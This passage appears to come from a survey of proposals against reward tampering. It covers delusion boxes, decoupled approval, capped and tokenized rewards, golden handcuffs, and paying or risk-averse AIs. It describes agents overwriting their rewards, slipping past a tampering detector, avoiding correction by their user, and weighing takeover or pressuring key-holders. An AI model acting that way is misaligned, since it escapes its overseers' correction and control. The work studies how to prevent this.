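Satisfying the AI requires knowing what it wants, which the satiation proposal describes as probably its biggest obstacle. In the proposal's trial on Claude Opus 4.6, which offered charitable donations as payment, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. An AI might also doubt that the payments will continue, particularly once the developers no longer depend on its trust. If a small part of its motivation is a desire for power, satisfying the rest could leave that desire driving its behavior. The proposal doesn't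 claim to work indefinitely, since an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be more confident of defeating humanity than of being paid.

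## Changing the objective so that tampering earns nothing

An agent rewarded for not tampering still has an objective that tampering would serve. A designer can instead try to change the objective so that the agent would gain nothing by tampering, even with full access to its reward hardware. Most such proposals keep the planning method and change only the quantities that the planner adds up.

### The delusion box

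The usual test case is the delusion box, a thought experiment from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between an agent and its surroundings and can replace anything the agent observes. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can write any other. In the office, the box could be a small computer spliced into the robot's camera cable and button wire.

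Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents would use the box:

- A reward-seeking agent would, because its reward is part of what it observes. It programs the box to report a 1 at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores by guessing its next observation. It has the box produce a sequence so regular that it rarely guesses wrong.
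- A knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many theories of its surroundings as possible. It would not use the box consistently, because the box hides the part of the world it still has something to learn from.

For the reward seeker, they also work out how sure it has to be that the box exists. Let p be that probability and r̄ the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

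p > 1/(2 − r̄)

For an office robot that earns 0.6 a step, the threshold is about 71 percent, and exploration can raise p that far.

Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments rather than full proofs. The results support the worry about a stream of rewards, since the box has to report a new 1 at every step. In a second version, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code, they argue for a simple special case that the best reward seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. LessWrong's *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already made part of this argument, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

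### Scoring the modelled world

The three agents that use the box do not care about what lies behind it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes an agent that would. It infers a model of its surroundings from all its past actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and so judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs and not about seeing happy dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them.

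In one of his two worked examples, a switch takes a new random position at every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. At each step the agent predicts the switch's next position, and it scores 1 if the switch is actually in that position. It can watch the switch or turn on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it observes. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. If the score depended on the *observed* position instead, the agent would do better with the box, averaging 1, because it could make each observation match its prediction.

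The agent has to learn that the switch is distinct from its image. It can do this by turning the box on for a step or two and then off again. The switch's old position reappears, so something other than the image must have stored it. Holding a sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera is almost the same experiment, but it leads to the opposite behaviour. Cohen's agent is trying to find out what its goal is, and the result supports the hypothesis that the goal depends on what the camera sees. Hibbard's designer has already specified that the goal depends on the switch, so the agent only has to find out where the switch is.

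With this kind of utility function, the agent gains nothing from the instantaneous solution, just as it gains nothing from the box. If the office robot scores plans by the number of clean desks in its model, writing 100 into the accumulator cleans no desks and uses up a step it could have spent working, and holding down the button is equally useless.

Hibbard admits that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe the target before the agent has a model, perhaps with text and pictures, and the agent may later find nothing in its model that fits the description. In a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned the rules has no reason to keep watching. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) addresses the worry that the model might be wrong. He replies that an agent with a bad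 model has simpler problems than wireheading, and gives the example that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Tampering is harder to prevent when the agent's utility depends on people's approval, because the agent can raise its utility by changing the people. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a dilemma. If the agent keeps learning people's latest values and scores outcomes by them, it gains by making people easier to please. But if it scores all outcomes by people's values on a single date, which its design periodically moves forward, it may have a reason to delete the part of the design that moves the date.

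His solution is for the agent's model to rate the same events twice, once using people's values from just before an action and once using their values afterwards. Suppose people would rate the result 0.6 by their earlier values and 0.8 by their later ones. The rise of 0.2 comes from the action changing their values, not from the result, so the agent records the action's value as 0. The strictest version disqualifies an action if it causes such a rise at any later time. A looser version considers only the average.

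Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that this would work, because the agent scores past actions by this rule and has to generalize to future ones. He expects statistical confidence at best. The rule also looks too broad. If a robot cleaned so well that people came to care more about clean desks, its good work might earn no credit.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

A utility function over the modelled world still leaves the agent free to change the function. The usual remedy is current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent judges future events by the reward function it has now, whatever function it may have by then. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007 on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. In their notation, a standard agent at step k maximizes the sum of

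R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ)

over the future steps t, whereas the modified agent maximizes the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ)

The only change is to the time index on the parameters. The standard agent uses the parameters in force at each future step, while the modified agent uses the current parameters for every step.

Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

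R = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

The user wants diamonds, but the parameters start out reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Stepping on a parameter's tile flips that parameter between +1 and −1. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to the values the user intends.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. Leaving out the time spent walking, the plans compare as follows:

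| Plan | Reward per step that the agent would receive | Score per step by its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the parameters alone and bring in the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond parameter and bring in everything | 3 | 1 |
| Accept the user's correction and bring in the diamond | 1 | −1 |

The standard agent chooses the plan worth 3, in which it makes both parameters positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. The modified agent values the same plan at 1 because its current reward function still subtracts a point for a diamond in the goal area, so it gains nothing by flipping the parameter.

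But the agent now collects rocks, and the user wanted diamonds. Whether the user can correct the agent depends on how it predicts its own later choices. Everitt and Hutter describe two variants.

One agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its behavior. It predicts that it would bring in the diamond after a correction, which is worth −1 by its present function, whereas avoiding the user keeps the 2. So it walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. They call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, which means making a plan and later acting against it.

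The TI-ignoring variant plans as if its current reward function will continue to determine its actions, even if the parameters change. It expects to bring in rocks and score 2 whether or not it steps on the user's tile, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the correction. The tile happens to be on the direct route, so the agent crosses it and receives the correction. At the next step it replans, this time to collect diamonds.

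An agent with such indifference also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and Hutter leave the choice to the designer, who must decide whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger. Among the conditions they list for the argument to hold is that the reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read it, the agent might want to rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

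The instantaneous solution, overwriting the total, moves no rocks, so neither variant has a reason to use it. But this depends on what the current reward function measures. If it measures the number in the accumulator, it rewards the agent for writing 100 there tomorrow. Current-reward-function optimization removes the incentive to change the reward function, but it doesn't stop the agent from satisfying a bad one with little effort.

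### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The rocks-and-diamonds agent can change two numbers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* considers agents that can rewrite their policy or utility function however they like, at any step, and proves what three kinds of agent would do:

| Agent | Which utility function judges the future? | Does it foresee that a rewrite changes its behaviour? | Result |
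|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | Rewrites its utility function to give the maximum always |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | Has no preference, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

The paper illustrates this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can replace a move with a command that makes its utility function return 1 for everything. No other action is better for the hedonistic agent, which afterwards only has to make sure that nobody reverses the edit. The realistic agent doesn't exploit the bug, because it foresees that a later self satisfied with every position would play worse chess, which is bad according to its current utility function.

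This single command still yields its return one step at a time, as Nayebi's REWIRE action does, so the theorem is also about taking control of a stream of rewards.

The result for realistic agents covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. In 2012, Hibbard had proved the weaker result that an agent will keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement. But if the original function is wrong, a realistic agent resists attempts to fix it. A realistic agent may also turn itself into one that no longer explores, because exploring usually lowers the expected score. The stronger theorem also covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out hacking the chess program to report a win.

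The ignorant agent has no preference about whether it is modified, and essentially the same property lets the indifferent rocks-and-diamonds agent accept correction. This property looks much worse in the self-modification setting, because the agent also has no preference against overwriting itself with rubbish.

### Treating reward as evidence

All these designs assume that somebody can write down the right function, and reinforcement learning is popular largely because it doesn't require this. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep that advantage. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function rather than the reward.

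This isn't enough by itself. Suppose the office robot thinks it 70 percent likely that its owner cares only about the desks and 30 percent likely that the owner cares only about the floor. If it cleans the desks and leaves the wire alone, it has a 70 percent chance of receiving a reward of 1, so the plan is worth 0.7. If it cleans the desks and also bridges the contacts, it is certain to receive a 1. It would take that 1 as proof that the desks were what mattered, so this plan is worth 1. The robot therefore tampers to get evidence that it cleaned the right thing. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent always values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

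The added restriction compares two predictions. The first is the probability that the robot will receive each possible reward, based on its model of its surroundings, including its sensors. The second is the probability that the resulting state *deserves* each reward, based on the robot's beliefs about what the owner wants. The robot may choose only actions for which the two agree. For honest cleaning, both probabilities are 70 percent. If the robot bridges the contacts, the first rises to 100 percent while the second stays at 70, so the restriction rules out bridging them without anyone having to list it as forbidden.

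For permitted actions, the value of an action a works out as

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over the possible states s and the candidate utility functions u. B is the probability that the action leads to the state, and C is the agent's current belief in the candidate. The reward has dropped out of the formula. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually gets, but it can't gain by choosing an action for the lesson it is bound to teach. A written total has no place in the formula either, unless one of the candidates says that the owner wants a large number in the accumulator.

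That exception is serious because Cohen's proximal model is such a candidate. If the robot starts out certain that its owner wants a high voltage on the input pin, both predictions for a bridged wire are 100 percent and the check lets the plan through. The check therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify these robustly. Their model is also simplified, with only one action and one reward. In a real system the two predictions would never agree exactly, so a designer would have to allow some tolerance, which the agent could exploit.

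### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) changes the training procedure instead of the planner. Ordinarily, an agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted feedback reinforces the action. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and is trained only on the supervisor's answer.

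Suppose a supervisor gives work an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. The agent works half the time and tampers the other half. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, half of the questions about work arrive while the agent happens to be tampering, so the answers average (1 + 11)/2 = 6. Answers to questions about tampering average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so work still averages 1 more than tampering.

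Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. They tested the method in a simulated 3D world called REALab, where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The agent had to gather small apples, unlock a door and take a large apple. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried the method with two training algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning, which learns a value for each action.

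| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Comparison agent with rewards it couldn't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

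The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent were presumably accidents. Decoupling brought tampering down to that level when used with policy gradients. But the approval agents without decoupling already showed most of the drop from 78 percent. All the approval agents were myopic, meaning they maximized only the approval for their next action. Without decoupling, such an agent tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it did not go looking for them.

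Uesato and colleagues also tried penalizing a standard agent whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

The figures are averages over only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which stood in for a supervisor with excellent judgment. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that never take place, including their long-term effects. By the paper's own account, the assumption about corruption is also too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the feedback only for questions about that same action. In the example above, if the robot tampered by persuading its owner that touching the wire is part of the job, answers about tampering might average 5 while answers about work stayed at 1.

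Since the agent looks only one approval ahead, it has no cumulative total to overwrite. It could still overwrite the memory cell that holds the approval with a fixed 10. Answers about work would then average 5.5 and answers about tampering 5, so training would still favour work, but by a smaller margin, which would shrink to almost nothing if the agent tampered nearly all the time. Decoupling does not help against an agent that edits its own weights, because such an edit takes effect without any feedback.

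### Making the criterion refer to the world

An agent that sees only part of its world can get reward it hasn't earned without changing its reward function, by tampering with its observations. In Everitt and Hutter's second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this tampering, because that function counts the pictures as diamonds.

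They adopt Hibbard's remedy, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. In this grid, the agent can later clear the pictures from its lens. To predict what it would see then, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, so its beliefs contain the information that a good reward function needs.

The reward function still has to read those beliefs, which in a trained network are lists of numbers without labels. Further training may change how the network encodes them. One version might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would then reward the opposite of what it should. A planner that foresees this may resist improvements to its own model of the world. And if the function misreads some beliefs, the agent can game the reward by getting itself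 to adopt them.

Some facts may never enter the agent's beliefs. If no observation the office robot could make would distinguish a clean floor from one with dirt under the carpet, training it to predict observations gives it no reason to represent the dirt.

### Learning the criterion without steering it

An agent that learns its criterion from people may also influence what it learns. Everitt and Hutter discuss two ways to prevent this. The agent can treat the user's wishes as a fixed unknown, and feedback as evidence of varying reliability about them. Or it can use the reward function that the user *would* have given it if it had followed some harmless default policy. In the grid, the default might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

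With the first method, the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, including feedback that the agent has corrupted. The agent can't learn this relation from data, because the wishes never appear in the data. The second method avoids that problem, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Both methods also give the agent a reason to seek more information, which it might get by interrogating the user against their will.

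### Installing the criterion in a trained network

Most of these agents exist as equations. A programmer can make a hand-built planner score future states with its current reward parameters, but a trained policy has no line of code where that change could be made. In Byrnes's actor-critic agent, the critic scores the plans, so protecting the reward function wouldn't make it determine which plans the agent chooses. Everitt and Hutter say their analysis covers the training objective, not whatever objective the trained model ends up with.

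In the REALab experiment, the Q-learning version of decoupled approval includes a statistical correction for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. When Uesato and colleagues left the correction out, tampering rose from 12 to 19 percent of episodes, even though the supervisor's feedback followed the same rule. A designer therefore can't infer the agent's objective from the feedback function alone. Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent trained under checks that keep tampering from increasing its reward would still refrain from tampering in situations unlike its training.

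## Capping or pricing what tampering can earn

A designer who can't be sure of installing the right objective could let the agent maximize reward but cap how much it can get. An agent that would gain very little by tampering may not find it worth the risk.

Suppose the office robot gets a reward of 0.95 for honest work and 0 for a failed attempt to tamper. If successful tampering could produce a reward of 1,000,000, tampering would have the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success was above roughly one in a million. With rewards capped at 1, that chance would have to be above 95 percent. The cap prevents a huge reward from making up for a small chance of success. The designer can also help make honest work the better choice by rewarding it reliably and making tampering risky.

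The drawback, as with the capped accumulator, is that the agent may be able to reach the maximum at once. The designer then has to hope that the agent keeps working even though it has an easy way to reach the maximum.

### A reward that never pays more than 0.75

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested that hope on small trained agents. In a grid puzzle called DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and shrinks the longer the agent takes. Metoyer added a homeostatic reward, which an agent gets for relieving needs that build up over time, as eating relieves hunger.

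The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up, and to open or close a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in the drive:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Picking up the key reduces one need from about 0.5 to 0 and earns a reward of about 0.25. The agent could drop the key and pick it up again, but the second reward would only cover the need's regrowth between pick-ups. The agent has already lost that much reward, because a growing need raises the drive and makes the reward negative.

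Over an episode of n steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

Without discounting, the sum telescopes, meaning that its middle terms cancel. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor below 1, the middle terms cancel only partly. Each of these Dₜ is added with weight γᵗ and subtracted with the larger weight γᵗ⁻¹, so the remainder can only lower the total, and no policy can earn more than 0.75 from this reward.

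Metoyer then gave the agent a reset action that sets all three needs to 0. This is reward tampering because it changes the state that the reward function reads. The proof still holds, since 0 is a legitimate value for the drive. But using the reset at the first step immediately earns the agent 0.75, the most that any behaviour could ever earn from the needs. That is very close to the instantaneous solution, except that the needs grow back, so the agent has to reset them occasionally to keep what it gained.

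### The best policy still reaches the goal

The reward for reaching the goal is separate from the needs, and the reset action doesn't affect it. An episode that misses the goal therefore earns at most 0.75, however often the agent uses the reset action. The shortest solution to a typical layout takes 17 steps, and reaching the goal in 17 steps earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98.

The comparison must also include the needs, because an agent can lose reward as they grow on the way to the goal. Metoyer computed the returns on 200 layouts with γ = 0.99. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best solution found for each DoorKey layout included one or two button presses and was worth at least 1.462, nearly twice the cap. An ideal planner would press the button for relief and then solve the puzzle.

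Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments. They assume a planner that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch. They still show that, on the layouts checked, the reward didn't favour giving up the task.

### What the trained agents did

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training.

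| Task | Runs that solved it without the reset action | Runs that solved it with the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor, a similar puzzle that ends with picking up a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The failed agents mostly acted at random. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, had a median between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, close to the 1.95 that results from choosing among the seven actions with equal probability. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected by chance. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

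Acting nearly at random also earned quite a high reward. In a later replay, the agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the cap. Their total return was about 0.7, less than half that of the best solutions on the same layouts.

The reward itself favours solving the puzzle, so the failure must therefore come from how the agent learns. Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full-length episode, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the cap before it has learned anything. The goal reward is rare, and the frequent small rewards may mask its effect during training. The logs fit this explanation. Most runs found the goal early, but of the 77 that found it and still failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to reach it.

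With advantage normalization, a standard PPO setting that rescales the training signal, adding a tamperable reward was worse than adding none. Agents trained on the goal reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also received the homeostatic reward solved it in all 20, but when they could tamper with that reward using the reset action, they solved it in only 1.

The cap did help against a cruder exploit, in which agents farm reward by picking up objects repeatedly. Metoyer compared the capped homeostatic reward with an unlimited bonus that gave a fixed amount for every pick-up. With normalization off, agents farmed the unlimited bonus in all 20 runs, picking up objects about 297 times per episode, and no agent farmed the capped reward. With normalization on, agents also farmed the capped reward when the needs grew fast, in up to 18 of 20 runs, even though this farming produced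 negative returns where Metoyer measured it.

So a designer can't rely on an incentive argument alone. The proof that tampering earns at most 0.75 and the calculation that solving the puzzle earns more are both sound, but neither shows what PPO will learn. It's unclear how widely this applies, because Metoyer used only two small puzzles and one training method. Metoyer also didn't vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which could matter a lot for agents that ended up acting at random.

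### Charging for each press

A small charge fixed the problem. Metoyer subtracted a cost from the agent's reward for every press and repeated the DoorKey experiment, with normalization on and slowly growing needs:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

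Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to rescue only about 3 of the 20 runs. On a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, and the agents' behaviour changed sharply somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. The agents still learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 than without the reset action.

The charge can be this small because of the cap. Without one, the designer would have to match whatever number the agent could write.

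But the penalty for tampering has to be enforced. In the experiment, the environment registered every press and the agent couldn't avoid the penalty. The designer of the office robot would need a detector for bridged contacts, altered code and every other form of tampering, and the detector's output would have to reach the agent through a part of the path it couldn't edit. Tampering by a method the designer hadn't thought of would go unpenalized.

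### Secret keys as rewards

Bostrom's cryptographic reward tokens combine a cap with a reward that the AI can't forge. The tokens, described in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*, are secret numbers that the designers generate before they build the AI. The AI's motivation system contains matching ciphers, so the AI values only these numbers. The designers hand out the keys at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and can quickly destroy the stored keys if it tries to seize them.

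Bostrom then caps the AI's utility, and each token gives the AI 99 percent of what remains below the cap. If the maximum is 1, the AI has 0.99 after one token and 0.9999 after two.

Suppose that cooperating carries a 1 percent risk of losing the next token and defecting carries a 2 percent risk. Suppose also that an AI that loses the token gets nothing more, because the designers destroy the keys. Then:

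- Cooperating is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, counting only the first token.
- Defecting is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if success gives the AI every token at once.

Bostrom's scheme in effect makes the AI extremely impatient. A long-term plan to seize all the keys would risk 99 percent of the remaining utility for the last 1 percent, so the AI cooperates. It faces the same comparison after each token, because everything still at stake has shrunk by the same factor.

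The margin in this example is only 0.0001, and it disappears if the AI doubts that the operator will reward it. Suppose it thinks there is a 3 percent chance that it won't be rewarded if it cooperates. Cooperating is then worth at most 0.97. Defecting is worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 if success brings even one token, so the AI defects.

A doubt that large would be reasonable. Bostrom notes that the operator might change their mind, demand better work, fail to notice that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. The operator also has to be able to tell whether the AI's work is in people's interest, because otherwise the tokens would reward any work that looks good.

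### If the agent can rewrite the part that checks the keys

The cipher stops the AI from guessing a key. But some code has to test each number that arrives and record whether it is genuine, and an AI that can edit this code could make it accept any number.

Whether the AI would do that depends on what it values. If it scores plans by the checking code's future output, the edit gives it the maximum immediately, and the keys in the vault no longer matter. If it scores plans by its present criterion, which counts only the original keys, making the checker accept every number doesn't help it get one. Bostrom seems to have this second kind of AI in mind, since he describes the tokens as something the AI couldn't attain by wireheading. His scheme therefore depends on current-reward-function optimization and can't replace it.

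Byrnes thinks the passage is dated, because people now rarely assume that a designer can simply give an AI a utility function. He believes the core of the idea still applies to the kind of learning agent he studies, which could come to want tokens just as it could come to want button presses. The precise 99 percent schedule is harder to apply to such an agent, since nobody writes down its utilities.

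The AI could also get around the cipher by pressuring the people who release the keys. Byrnes mentions splitting control among several people so that a certain number have to agree, which would at least force the AI to deceive or threaten more than one person.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Another design, which needs no secrets, has the agent count a reward of exactly 1 as success and treat every other number, whether 0.6 or 10,000, as 0. This restriction has to be part of the rule the agent uses to score its plans. Giving the button only two positions wouldn't be enough, because an agent that can edit its memory could store a third value.

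An agent like this has no use for a larger number or for more memory to store one. It can still gain by making the 1 more likely, so it tampers if

P(reward of 1 | tampering) > P(reward of 1 | honest work)

Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of takeovers and wrongly penalizes 10 percent of honest work, and the agent otherwise always gets a reward of 1. Honest work then gets the reward 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a takeover. The agent would do better by attempting a takeover only if the monitor missed more than 90 percent of them.

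The designer might want to make honest work even safer, since every wrongful penalty gives the agent a reason to rebel. One way is to enforce only one penalty in six, chosen at random. Honest work then succeeds about 98 percent of the time, but a takeover succeeds 85 percent of the time because most deserved penalties also go unenforced. The gap between the two success rates shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 13.

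The calculation also assumes that the agent can't affect the penalty. An agent that completes its takeover in a few milliseconds has the reward before anyone can react. Automating the penalty would make the response faster, but it would also give the agent another program to fool. As with the tokens, someone has to install this scoring rule in the agent and keep it from being replaced.

### Making unfamiliar schemes look dangerous

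A cap limits what the agent can gain from tampering, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a large possible loss. The paper's idealized agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that they could go as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent comes to expect more of the same as long as it sticks to familiar behaviour. Anything new might still lead to −L, and the agent has too little to gain to make up for that risk.

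For the office robot, let L be 999 and measure value as an average reward per step. Honest cleaning is worth 0.6, and the robot has done it so often that it no longer fears a disaster. Bridging the contacts would give it a 1 at every step, but the robot thinks there is a probability q that it would instead get −999 forever. Bridging is then worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−999) = 1 − 1000q

This is less than 0.6 if q is above 0.04 percent. If the worst reward the robot could imagine were 0, q would have to be above 40 percent to deter it from tampering.

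The agent also has one or more mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. A mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, a 0.2 percent chance of the worst outcome is enough to trigger this. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from what they do. The probability of a random takeover falls over time. It is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000.

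Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. Their safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognize from the record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. If L is large enough, the agent's own planning will never cause that event for the first time, though a mentor might. This is because the agent considers every computable theory of its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. One fairly simple theory is that everything continues as before until the event happens, and every reward after that is −L. Past experience can't refute this theory, because the event has never happened.

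The required L doubles with every bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, so a 100-bit program requires an L of about 10³⁰ times an unspecified constant. Raising L also makes the agent hand control to its mentors more readily. Because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, it may then avoid harmless actions and never achieve results that its mentors couldn't. The protection also weakens as an event recurs and becomes familiar, for example when a mentor bridges the contacts a few times to test the robot.

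Recognizing tampering that leaves no simple trace in the agent's record takes a longer program, so it would require a larger L. The mentors must also be safe, and the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that no computer can run the agent as defined, and they haven't tested an approximation. Their method is still unusual because the designer doesn't have to list the forms of tampering in advance, as charging for each press requires.

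### Paying the agent what it wants

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI nearly everything it wants that is cheap to provide, and describes how developers might set the payment. On a real task, they offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment for cooperating and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1 percent chance of a neutral outcome. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent, then pay that amount throughout deployment unless they catch the AI undermining their control.

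Some AIs might prefer the gamble however large the guaranteed payment is. A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the proposal suggests paying these AIs with a lottery, which is an all-or-nothing reward. An AI that cooperates gets the maximum payment with probability

p = 0.99 + 0.01 × task score

and otherwise gets nothing. An AI that scores 0.5 has a 99.5 percent chance of being paid, and one that the developers catch subverting them has none.

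With 99 percent guaranteed, however, only the last 1 percent depends on how well the AI works. It might become lazy, for instance by giving up after its code fails the tests a few times. Some people who commented on drafts of the proposal couldn't see why an AI would become less useful, while others considered it almost certain. More training could restore the effort, but it might make the AI care more about the last 1 percent, which would undo the satiation.

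Metoyer's results are another reason for caution, because agents that could get most of a capped reward without working never learned to work. The proposal's main example avoids this problem because the developers don't apply the satiating reward to the model in use. They would run into it if they trained the AI on that reward.

The method also works best for wishes that developers can grant separately on each task. If an AI wants its weights stored permanently, for example, developers can't honestly offer that repeatedly at different odds. An AI that overestimates its abilities might also attempt a takeover that a better-informed one would reject.

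### Making the agent averse to risk

Developers could instead train the AI to be satisfied with modest payments. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, argue for making AIs risk-averse about resources such as money, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. They recommend a form called constant absolute risk aversion, for which the utility of x dollars is

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

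This never rises above 0, so it is another kind of cap. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses α = 0.01 per dollar in its experiments. At that value, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to the AI.

The cap has a large effect on the price of cooperation. Suppose a rebellion would bring the AI unlimited wealth if it succeeded and leave it no worse off if it failed. A guaranteed payment is then enough if it exceeds −100 ln(1 − p) dollars, where p is the rebellion's chance of success:

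| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $69 |
| 90% | $230 |
| 99% | $461 |
| 99.9% | $691 |

An AI that simply maximized its expected wealth would want $500 million to give up a 50 percent chance of $1 billion.

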